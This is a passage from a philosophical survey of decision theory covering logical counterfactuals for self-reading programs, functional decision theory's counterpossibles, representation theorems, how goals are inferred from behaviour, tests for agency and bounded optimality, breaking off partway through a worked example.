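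Proof length is also an unreliable sign of which conditionals are genuine. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a program that gets 5 for act 2. For act 1, it gets 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't. It performs act 1 only if those axioms prove that act 1 leads to 10. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove this, because the program would then perform act 1 and the axioms would in effect have proved their own consistency. They do prove that act 1 leads to 0, because the program would perform it only if the axioms were inconsistent. But the axioms are consistent, so it seems that act 1 would have led to 10.

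Another suggestion is to make the program slightly unsure of what it will do, since its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this makes the alternatives possible but doesn't ensure that the program judges them sensibly. Suppose a robot almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then expect disaster if it goes right, because damaged circuits would make it do many other things badly, but that is a poor reason to go left. A program could instead sometimes act at random and learn from the results, but this takes many similar occasions. Slepnev also objects to using randomness in games between copies of a program, because the copies would need to randomize together, which isn't realistic.

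The best-known repair is Nesov's, which appears in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The program first checks whether its axioms prove that it won't perform some act. If they do, it performs that act at once, which is called "playing chicken with the universe". Otherwise, it looks for the result of each act and chooses the act with the best result.

If the axioms are sound, the program never has to apply its rule of taking any action they prove it won't take. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem they proved that leaving the $1,000 leads to $42. They also prove that it leads to $1,000,000, so they would prove that the program doesn't leave the $1,000. The program would then leave it immediately, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So sound axioms yield only the genuine results, and the program takes the million. The contrary program from the previous section also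 does the opposite of whatever it predicts, but here that behavior rules out spurious results.

The model is idealized because the program consults an oracle that can tell whether any statement is provable, which no real computer can do in general. In a similar model, Benson-Tilsen proved that playing chicken, or using an equivalent search order, is the only strategy guaranteed to find the best act. The equivalent search order begins by checking whether each act provably leads to the best conceivable outcome. If the program could prove that it won't perform an act, it could also prove that the act leads to that outcome. It would then perform the act, contradicting the first proof, just as it would when playing chicken.

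Benson-Tilsen still finds the repair unappealing. The program seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that it would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to probabilities. A program could immediately perform any act it assigned probability zero, but that might raise the act's probability only to an infinitesimal.

The rule also limits what the program can assume. Suppose the machine in the desert adds "the driver gave me a ride" to its axioms. If the driver is never wrong, it follows that the machine pays and doesn't keep the money. The rule then makes it keep the money. The driver, running the same code, would predict this and leave the machine in the desert. To get a ride, the machine has to reason without assuming that it got one, much as UDT recommends.

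Finally, the method works for a program's own choices but not for the choices of programs in general. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a program that always returns "low", in a world where "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Someone who uses proof search to find this program's best act may get the answer "medium". Because the program provably never returns "medium", one can prove that if it returns "medium", it earns 3. With the engineer's single rule "pay", an outside proof searcher could likewise prove that keeping the money leads to any sum.

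### Supposing that a function gives a different output

FDT doesn't use proof search, but it faces the same difficulty in a different form. Yudkowsky and Soares state their theory with a graph that shows which facts depend on which. To evaluate an act, the agent sets one variable in the graph by hand, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest alone. In CDT, the variable is the agent's physical act. In FDT, it is the output of the agent's decision function:

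FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* is the graph, *x* is the agent's observations, *V* is the value of the outcome and E is the expected value. The "do" operation sets a variable directly. The driver's forecast depends on the function but not on the physical act, so FDT recommends paying and CDT doesn't.

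The function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If that output is "pay", supposing that it is "keep" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 7336. Philosophers call such a supposition a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT needs counterpossibles and that no satisfactory account of them exists. They also have no general method for constructing the graph, and they describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares admit much the same in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

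The engineer can compare code that pays with code that refuses without supposing anything impossible, because they are two different programs and each does exactly what it must. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it doesn't help the machine to evaluate what would happen if it ran a different function. The driver read the code that the machine actually has. If the machine's comparison changes its code but keeps the driver's forecast fixed, it gets the wrong answer. If the forecast changes too, the comparison has to assume that anyone who reads the machine's actual code reads it as doing something else, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

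Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. This is a good reply for an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output, but it is less convincing for one that has, because mathematicians who have proved a theorem don't go on exploring what would happen if it were false.

Schwarz is more worried in *On Functional Decision Theory*. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent's supposition works like that, everything follows from it. If FDT had recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty, and it would also have held a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities would also be incoherent, because it would presumably remain certain of the basic axioms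 of arithmetic while supposing something they jointly rule out, and no ordinary probability function allows that.

Schwarz also asks what should stay fixed when an agent using FDT imagines giving a different answer to a problem. If its answer to a second, unrelated problem may change too, FDT could recommend an act in the first problem because of the benefits of a different act in the second.

MacAskill makes a similar point about Yudkowsky and Soares's sum. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so the nearest world in which the sum has a different answer might contain no atoms. A machine that compared paying with what happens in that world would pay, but not for the right reason.

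Schwarz's alternative is for the agent to suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which could be true because some possible agents do choose A, even if this one doesn't. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, builds on this by separating two readings of "my decision algorithm". If the winning lottery number is 12, then "the winning number could have been odd" is false if "the winning number" means 12 itself, but true if it means whichever number wins. Similarly, an agent can suppose that its algorithm, whichever one that is, recommends paying. According to Kocurek, this gives FDT's usual verdicts without supposing anything impossible.

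That solves the problem for most people, who don't know exactly how they make decisions, but not for an agent that is certain which algorithm it runs and stays certain whatever it supposes. Kocurek notes that a program that can read its own code may be such an agent. For these agents, Kocurek defends counterpossibles and answers the worry about probabilities by distinguishing the agent's use of words such as "not" from the theorist's. An agent can entertain a contradiction by reinterpreting its own terms, while the theorist's description of the agent's probabilities stays consistent. But which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and Kocurek leaves that question open.

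### Code that would have been different

If the machine has read its own code, it could also drop the assumption that it would have read the same code whatever it did. Jessica Taylor, in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A and then performs act X. Later it runs A and finds that A outputs X, but it remembers feeling that it could have performed Y. If it holds its code fixed, it could have performed Y only in a world where A outputs Y, and no such world exists.

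Taylor answers that the robot shouldn't hold its code fixed. If it had performed Y, its code would have been a different program, B, and it wouldn't have seen A. Taylor calls this *policy-dependent source code*. The alternative world is then consistent, because in it somebody wrote B instead of A.

When the machine reasons this way in the city, it faces the same question as the engineer. If it considers keeping the money, it is considering having been given code that keeps the money. The driver would have read that code and probably driven on. If the machine also goes back to the probabilities from before the trip, it compares $989,010 with $10,000, as the engineer did.

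The drawback of Taylor's view is its strange implication that the code the robot reads today depends on its whole policy, including what it would do after reading it. It also implies that if the code had been different, the robot's programmers would have had to do something different too, and so on back through history. We normally assume that what someone sees today can depend on what she did yesterday but not on what she will do tomorrow.

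A commenter on Taylor's post argued that policy-dependent source code could lead to bad decisions. Suppose a robot has repeatedly chosen between left and right, and left has always paid $10 and right $5. To consider going right, it has to imagine a world in which its programmers gave it code that goes right despite that experience. That world might also differ from ours in other ways, such as paying $100 for going right. The robot would then go right because of a payoff that exists only in the imagined world. Taylor replied that it is stranger still to imagine that a perfect maximizer with the same code would go right. It is easier to suppose that the robot isn't a perfect maximizer. That explains why its code might differ, but not why the rewards in the imagined world should matter to a choice in this one. Taylor has since said that policy-dependent source code works less well than she originally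 thought.

The other alternative in Taylor's post is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. While the program is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, and it can use conditionals like Slepnev's. Once it knows, those conditionals are trivial and no longer useful. But observers who know different amounts will judge the same act differently, which makes it hard for one agent to say whether another chose well.

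### Which program is the machine running?

All these proposals assume there is a fact about which function a machine computes, and about whether a predictor computes it too. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that works identically, except that it shows a minus sign exactly where the first doesn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning in the foreign country, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the calculators themselves settles which algorithm the foreign one runs.

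If he is right, nothing settles whether the driver ran the machine's algorithm either, and FDT recommends paying under one interpretation and keeping the money under another. Looser standards for what counts as running an algorithm make this problem worse, because some process in the US economy might then happen to match the machine's decision function under a suitable interpretation. To imagine a different output, the machine would have to imagine a different economy, which is plainly irrelevant to whether it should pay.

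Soares and Fallenstein had noticed a practical version of this problem, which is how an agent can recognize its own algorithm when someone has written it in another programming language or disguised it. An agent that uses proof search doesn't have to find the copies separately, because a proof about what world() returns accounts for them wherever they are. But this requires a complete description of the world as code, which a machine in a real desert doesn't have.

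In a July 2026 reply to MacAskill, Stuart Armstrong proposed what he calls "pragmatic FDT". He asks whether anyone can build, check and use a correspondence between two algorithms, and doesn't try to say when they are really the same. The two calculators pass this test easily. We can work out what either one will show from the other's output by keeping the inputs the same and adding or removing a minus sign, whatever the minus sign was meant to mean.

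An agent that follows pragmatic FDT first calculates the expected value of the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for processes in the world that seem to correspond to its own decision-making. For each one, it estimates how much it could gain if its choice also fixed that process's output, and weights the gain by the probability that the correspondence is real. If it finds no better act, it performs the one that CDT recommends.

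For example, suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem would otherwise give the opaque box an even chance of holding the million. CDT's choice, taking both boxes, is then worth $501,000. Let *q* be the probability that the predictor's forecast really corresponds to the agent's decision. Taking only the opaque box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $500,000, which exceeds $501,000 when *q* is above 0.2%.

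The agent can look for evidence of a correspondence in ordinary ways, such as comparing code or giving both processes many different inputs and trying to make them disagree. It can also check a predictor's record, including with randomized trials. The agent excludes the US economy because Armstrong knows of no usable correspondence between it and anyone's brain. It also excludes a predictor who relies only on the agent's nationality, because the agent's choice doesn't determine that nationality.

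This is a good answer to the calculator example, partly because it requires less than FDT seemed to need. The driver and the machine can run different programs as long as their outputs match in the cases that matter, so the driver only needs to track the relevant part of the machine's policy. This doesn't settle whether the agent should act on a correspondence once it has found one. CDT's defenders would say that it shouldn't if the driver has already made his forecast.

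Armstrong's proposal doesn't explain what it would mean for the agent to give an output that its code rules out. He suggests that the agent should stop reasoning from a supposition before it reaches a contradiction, and that fixed rules about what counts as a correspondence will ensure this, much as Slepnev's limit on proof length did. Armstrong concedes that someone could exploit these rules, such as a predictor who rewards the agent only for choosing the option it ranks second.

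## Whether rationality requires calculating expected utility

An agent that follows Armstrong's pragmatic FDT calculates an expected value for each act it considers. The engineer's single rule "pay" calculates nothing, yet it is worth $989,010 to her, as much as a program that works through both of her sums. If rational agents maximize expected utility, do they have to calculate it themselves?

"Rational agents maximize expected utility" can be a claim about behavior, that a rational agent's choices fit some set of probabilities and utilities, or about process, that she reaches those choices by calculating with probabilities and utilities. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* presents the theory as making only the claim about behavior. On this account, expected utility is a way to assess the results of a decision procedure, and rational agents need only act as if they maximized it.

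Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, notes that agents can use decision theory to guide their own choices, and that other people can use it to assess, explain or predict those choices. Only an agent who uses the theory as a guide has to calculate anything.

### What the representation theorems prove

The claim about behavior gets much of its support from *representation theorems*, which derive utilities, and sometimes probabilities, from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. It applies to anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

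1. She can compare any two lotteries.
2. If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. If she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. Mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two she prefers.

The theorem states that some utility function then gives each outcome a number so that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes such a function as *representing* her preferences. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

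We can find these utilities from a machine's choices. We assign $1,000,000 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, then offer the machine either $999,000 for certain or a gamble that pays $1,000,000 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. If it starts to favor the gamble once *p* passes 0.999, its utility for $999,000 is 0.999. A more cautious machine might switch only once *p* passes 0.9999, and its utility for the same sum would be 0.9999.

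In Leonard Savage's theorem (1954), an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If an agent's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, they determine both a utility function and a probability for each event, so the probabilities need not be known in advance. Suppose a machine treats all 100 balls in an urn as equally likely to be drawn, and is indifferent between winning a prize if the driver's forecast is right and winning it if the drawn ball is one of the 99 red ones. Its probability that the forecast is right is then 0.99. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains that several of the axioms must hold for preferences to fit expected utility, so researchers can test whether people's choices fit the theory by testing those axioms.

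Neither theorem has a premise about how the agent arrives at her preferences. A lookup table that stored a suitable answer to every question about lotteries would satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It would therefore have a utility function, even though it stored no utilities.

Even when a program calculates, the derived numbers may not be the ones it uses. It could store the square root of each probability, such as 0.9 for 0.81, and square it before weighting an outcome. It would then make the same choices as a program that stores the probabilities themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accepts that the derived functions need not match an agent's actual beliefs and desires, but suggests that they are still the best explanation of the agent's preferences. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* also stresses that the theorems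 used to derive probabilities don't guarantee that they measure the agent's confidence. We may have to settle for the best explanation of a person's preferences, but we can check which numbers a program uses by reading its code.

If utility only measures preference, an agent also can't form her preferences by consulting her utilities. That would be circular, because other people derive those utilities from the preferences she already has. Buchak reports a related complaint from Bermúdez that if choices reveal preferences and utility only measures them, utility can't explain what causes anyone's choices.

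### A utility function for every program

The theorems are informative only if some preferences violate their conditions. Suppose a machine will pay a cent to swap a cherry for a banana, another cent to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. After all three swaps, it has a cherry again and three cents less. These preferences are circular, so no utility function over fruit fits them.

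But perhaps the machine likes swapping fruit. If we count "a cherry after three swaps" as a different outcome from "a cherry", its preferences no longer go in a circle. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, based an objection on this kind of freedom, which AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* sets out before arguing against his conclusion. Any behavior maximizes expected utility for some utility function, even that of a creature that only twitches. One recipe is to give value 1 to whatever the program outputs and 0 to everything else. Here it is for three programs in the city, one of which pays only on odd-numbered dates:

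| Program | Value of paying | Value of keeping the money | Act with the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 1 | 0 | Pay |
| Always keeps the money | 0 | 1 | Keep the money |
| Pays on odd dates, run on the 7th | 1 | 0 | Pay |
| Pays on odd dates, run on the 8th | 0 | 1 | Keep the money |

The values belong to the outputs themselves, so the program's beliefs about the driver make no difference. The chosen output has an expected utility of 1 and the alternative has 0. So the claim that a rational agent's behavior fits *some* probabilities and utilities doesn't, alone, exclude any program that gives one output for each input, including these.

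An obvious reply is to restrict the utility functions, and hence what counts as a different outcome. Bermúdez treats deciding what counts as a different outcome as a problem for every use of decision theory. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same options are described as losing 400 lives for certain or a one-third chance that nobody dies, most prefer the gamble. These preferences are consistent if "200 saved" and "400 lost" are different outcomes, but not if they are the same one.

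The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes differ only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one of them. His rule would deal with the machine that pays on odd dates, since the date alone is no reason to pay. Bermúdez objects that we can't apply the rule without already knowing which preferences are rational. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to derive all of rationality from consistency, but much less serious for someone willing to assume something about what is worth caring about.

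In the desert we can count the engineer's dollars. If breakdowns are equally likely on odd and even dates, a program that pays only on odd dates is worth half of $989,010 plus half of $10,000, or $499,505. It is clearly worse than one that always pays. Counting dollars there still doesn't settle whether the machine should pay once it is in the city.

### Goals and competence

Someone who watches the machine without knowing the engineer has a harder problem. When it does something that seems foolish, the observer must work out whether it is pursuing its goal badly or pursuing a different goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent's policy into a *reward function*, which scores acts in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's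 skill and biases. They point out that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy regardless. Applied to a machine that always pays, this and two similar constructions give the following readings:

- The machine has no goal, and would pay whatever its goal was.
- Its goal is to pay, and it always does what is best for its goal.
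- Its goal is to avoid paying, and it always does what is worst for its goal.

All of these predict the same behavior in every situation, so more observation won't distinguish them. The same ambiguity affects the decision theories. A machine that pays might follow UDT and care only about money, or it might follow CDT and prefer losing $1,000 to leaving a debt unpaid. We could test which is true with a driver who gives everyone a ride without forecasting anything. The UDT machine would keep the money and the debt-averse machine would pay. But if the machine keeps the money, someone can still insist that it follows CDT and minds leaving debts only to drivers who make accurate forecasts.

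Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest reading doesn't work either. They measure a reading's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Applying a reading's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no reading can be much simpler than the policy. The three strange readings are almost that simple, because we can construct each from the policy with a few extra instructions.

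A sensible account of a human being is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong that bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible account from one in which the person has the opposite goals and acts against them, because reversing both the goals and how the person pursues them adds almost nothing to the description.

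This argument is partly informal, because the result assumes a "reasonable" programming language and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture, with supporting reasons, that the sensible account is more complex. But the problem remains even if simplicity merely fails to rule out the strange readings, since someone who acts on the wrong one could seriously harm the agent's real goals.

They conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People evidently share many of these, because they often agree about who is being irrational. The desert example includes one such assumption, that the machine has no aims besides the engineer's. This lets us say that the odd-date program serves her badly. Without it, we might say that the program's aim is to follow the calendar and that it does so well.

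*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates goals from competence by making assumptions of this kind. The researchers set the task themselves, and measure the capabilities it requires separately. They then compare an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of those capabilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

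Suppose random choices would score 20 on a task, an agent could score 70 with its capabilities, and it actually scores 60. The agent gains 40 of the 50 points it could gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.8. An agent that measures blocks badly may build a poor tower and still have a goal-directedness of 1, if it does as well as its measuring allows. The measure distinguishes an agent that can't do better from one that doesn't try, but only relative to a goal that the researchers chose.

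### The same outputs from a table

A program can achieve an agreed goal without comparing options. The best-known argument that this matters is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which holds that whether behavior is intelligent depends on how it comes about. Block imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation of a certain length. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins the way the current one has, and replies with the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

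The engineer's comparing program and her lookup table are a similar pair. They give the same outputs, but only the program compares anything when it runs. If rationality requires only that behavior fit the right probabilities and utilities, they are equally rational.

The table and the comparing program fail in different ways, which is one reason to treat them differently. Suppose the engineer mistypes an entry, so that the table's output is not to pay $1,000 to a driver who is 99% accurate. Nothing else in the table conflicts with this entry, and the table contains no faulty reasoning, only the engineer's typing error. If the comparing program also doesn't pay in the same situation, it has a false belief, a strange goal or a mistake in its arithmetic, and we can point to the step that failed.

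However, calculating is not what makes a choice good. Schwarz's student compared her options too, and still chose badly. The table's payment is worth as much to the engineer as the comparing program's, but the table has no reasoning of its own to assess. We can therefore call its payment the right act, by whatever standard we use for acts, while crediting the engineer with the reasoning.

A common reply to Block is that such tables are far too big to exist. A table with three inputs, each with 100 possible values, needs only a million entries, but one with 40 such inputs needs 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good behavior across many situations is therefore strong evidence of a suitable process, as with McCarthy's apes, but Block's argument requires only that such a table be possible in principle.

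### Agents and devices

Dennett starts instead from how we predict what a system will do. We can predict from its physical makeup, which he calls the *physical stance*, or we can take the *intentional stance*, treating the system as a rational agent and working out what it should do given its beliefs and desires. On this approach, it makes sense to treat something as an agent when doing so is a good way to predict it.

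Block's distinction then matters much less. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot. Dennett can accept this and still think, as he told *Reason*, that a choice machine is freer than one that follows a list of rules, because the intentional stance is a way to predict a machine and doesn't depend on how the machine works inside.

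Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into a calculation. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* description gives a goal that the system pursues, perhaps with occasional mistakes. An observer starts out thinking that the two kinds of description are equally likely, and asks how probable each makes the observed behavior:

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

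They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons, where each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device reacted only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
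| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle that took a poor route still counts as an agent because its balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then change its goal. It was classified as an agent if the observer allowed for such changes, and as a device if not. The result therefore depends on which goals and reactions the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues intend this, and they call the probability subjective.

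This partly answers the triviality objection, because a goal counts in favor of agency only if it predicts the behavior better than simple reactions do. It avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem largely by assumption, since the observer considers only a few goals and assumes that the agent is fairly good at pursuing them. It can't distinguish the engineer's comparing program from her table, because both produce the same behavior.

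McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how little one can conclude without such assumptions. They describe a system's supposed beliefs and goal together, as an environment the system believes it is in and a success it tries to achieve at least once. They prove that a behavior is the only best one for some such description exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic program, we can suppose it believes that any departure from what it actually does would make success impossible. Random behavior can't be uniquely best, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviors that would do equally well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, gives the full proofs.

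McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" for anyone who hopes to recognize agents by special features of their behavior. The result doesn't refute Orseau and colleagues, who rank descriptions instead of asking only whether one exists. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the trivial description would often be useful, and suspect that limits on a system's memory or reasoning will help explain why some descriptions are better than others.

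One of their examples shows how much as-if beliefs can differ from the beliefs an agent would use in a calculation. A system has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and moving to environment X. Otherwise it moves to environment Y without having succeeded. It can't tell which environment it is in. Act A would bring a second success in X, and act B would bring a first success in Y. Since only one success matters, it should choose B. Someone who infers beliefs from the act might conclude that the system is sure it is in Y. A system that worked the problem out would think X nine times as likely as Y, but would still choose B because it has nothing left to gain in X.

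### A thermostat with the wrong heater

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They think it is a mistake to look only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximize profit, however, would change the price if its customers cared more about cost.

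Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chooses, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has time to learn this, it should start choosing left. Similar experiments can identify what the mouse is after. If its position stopped affecting whether it got cheese, it would no longer care how slippery the ice was, so it wants the position only for the cheese.

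A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is below 20°C and off otherwise. In a room at 17°C, it runs the heater until the room is warm enough. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler that uses the same switch, the thermostat turns the cooler on at 17°C, and the cooler stays on as the room gets colder. To keep the room near 20°C, the thermostat would need the opposite rule.

| System | Response to the cooler | Agent by this test? |
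|---|---|---|
| The thermostat alone | Follows the old rule | No |
| The thermostat and a designer who knows about the cooler | The designer builds in the opposite rule | Yes |
| A thermostat that tests what its switch does and adjusts | Reverses its own rule | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues discuss the first two cases and treat machines that learn from rewards the same way. They count the training process together with the policy it produces as an agent, but usually not the finished policy alone, because it no longer adapts after training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

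The cooler example has a counterpart in the desert case. Suppose the driver reverses his habit and rescues only machines that he expects not to pay. The single rule "pay" still pays, and so does the lookup table, which has no entry for such a driver. The comparing program refuses if it can represent the change and learns of it in time. But if we count the engineer as part of the system, even the single rule passes the test, because she would have written "refuse" for this driver.

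The comparing program adapts to this change on its own and the table doesn't, which seems to give Block the distinction he wanted. But if the driver's accuracy falls to 50% instead, both refuse. Strictly speaking, neither program's policy has changed, because a policy covers every possible observation, including news about the driver. If we still say that the comparing program adapted, we should say the same of the table. And if the engineer extended the table to cover every report the comparing program can process, the two would respond identically to every change anyone could report to them. So Block's argument also works against tests of what a system *would* do.

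To tell these programs apart, we have to look at how they work, or at traces of it such as delays and characteristic errors. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test based on whether a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs that change as beliefs should, and its acts as the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. That is more demanding than matching outputs, but it still doesn't require the system to compare its options. Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), comes closer, because one of its five dimensions is whether a system predicts the consequences of its acts and uses the predictions in later decisions. But it judges whether a goal is stable by how consistently the system acts and how well it resists attempts to redirect it, and a large enough table could pass that part.

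### Where the agent ends

Whether the thermostat is an agent depends on whether we include its designer in the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every feature of agency is relative in this way. Someone has to decide where the system ends, which variables could be the source of its acts, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so, if we allow goals like that. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to do so show only how well a formal model fits a system.

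Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They have no formal proof, and they themselves suggest that predictive power could be a reason to prefer one choice to another. Kenton and colleagues also accept that their results depend on the choice of variables, but once those are fixed, an experiment can settle whether the system adapts. The best place to draw the boundary depends on what we want to know. We should leave the designer out when predicting what an installed thermostat will do with a cooler, but we have to include her to explain why thermostats usually suit the heaters they come with.

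## The best program for a limited machine

An engineer can install only a program that her machine can run, and the program is useless if it finishes too late. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian based a definition of rationality on these limits in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They proposed requiring whole programs to be optimal, rather than single acts or the deliberation before each act.

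### From acts to programs

On the classical view, a *perfectly rational* agent always performs the act with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Finding that act takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. Under a weaker standard, the agent only has to eventually find the act that was best when it started thinking. A chess program could meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

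The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that agents should account for the time and effort of deliberation when they maximize expected utility. For each decision, the agent would choose the best combination of thinking and acting. But choosing how to think also takes thought, and is often harder than the original problem. A chess player with three minutes for a move does better to follow a rule of thumb about when to stop thinking than to spend two of those minutes working out how best to use all three. Russell and Subramanian argue that we can't justify such a rule by looking at one decision, because some other way of thinking would have been better on that occasion. The rule is justified, if at all, by how well a program that follows it does across many decisions.

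Their definitions separate a program from what it does. An *agent function* is a policy that gives an act for each moment, depending on everything observed up to then. An *agent program* is code that runs on a particular machine, *M*. While *M* is still computing, it counts as doing nothing, so a program that finds the right act too late produces a different function from one that finds it in time. Every program produces an agent function on *M*, but many agent functions cannot be produced by any program on *M*.

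The value of a program *l* is how well things go when it runs, averaged over a set **E** of environments it might face:

*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) × *U*(what happens when *l* runs on *M* in *E*)

Here *p* is the designer's probability for each environment and *U* is the utility of everything that happens in it. A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest value out of all agent functions. A *bounded-optimal* agent has the best program that its machine can run:

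best program = the *l* that maximizes *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), among all programs that *M* can run

Suppose the environments are chess games against grandmasters under tournament rules. The perfect function gives the act with the most expected points at every moment on the clock. A program that searched every line of play to the end would lose on time long before it found the best move. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on an ordinary personal computer could produce the perfect function. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 67,108,864 bits, so it can hold only 2 to the power of 67,108,864 programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program has the best expected score. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says the point of the proposal is that the problem it sets must have a solution.

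In these definitions, the environment reacts only to the machine's acts, so they don't cover a driver who reads its code. To include that case, we let a program's value depend on its code as well as its acts, as the engineer did when she compared $989,010 with $10,000.

### Programs made of rules

Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a machine much simpler than a chess computer, but not the best chess program. The machine has a stock of rules, each of which takes some time to run and then recommends an act of a certain average quality. A program is a sequence of rules. When time runs out, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has so far.

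If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is a single rule, the best one that finishes in time. If each second of thinking has a fixed cost, the best program is again a single rule, the one whose quality is highest after subtracting the cost of running it. Running several rules can help when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose that one rule takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs the first rule and then the second, it has an answer of quality 0.2 from second 2 to second 7, and one of quality 0.5 after that:

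0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

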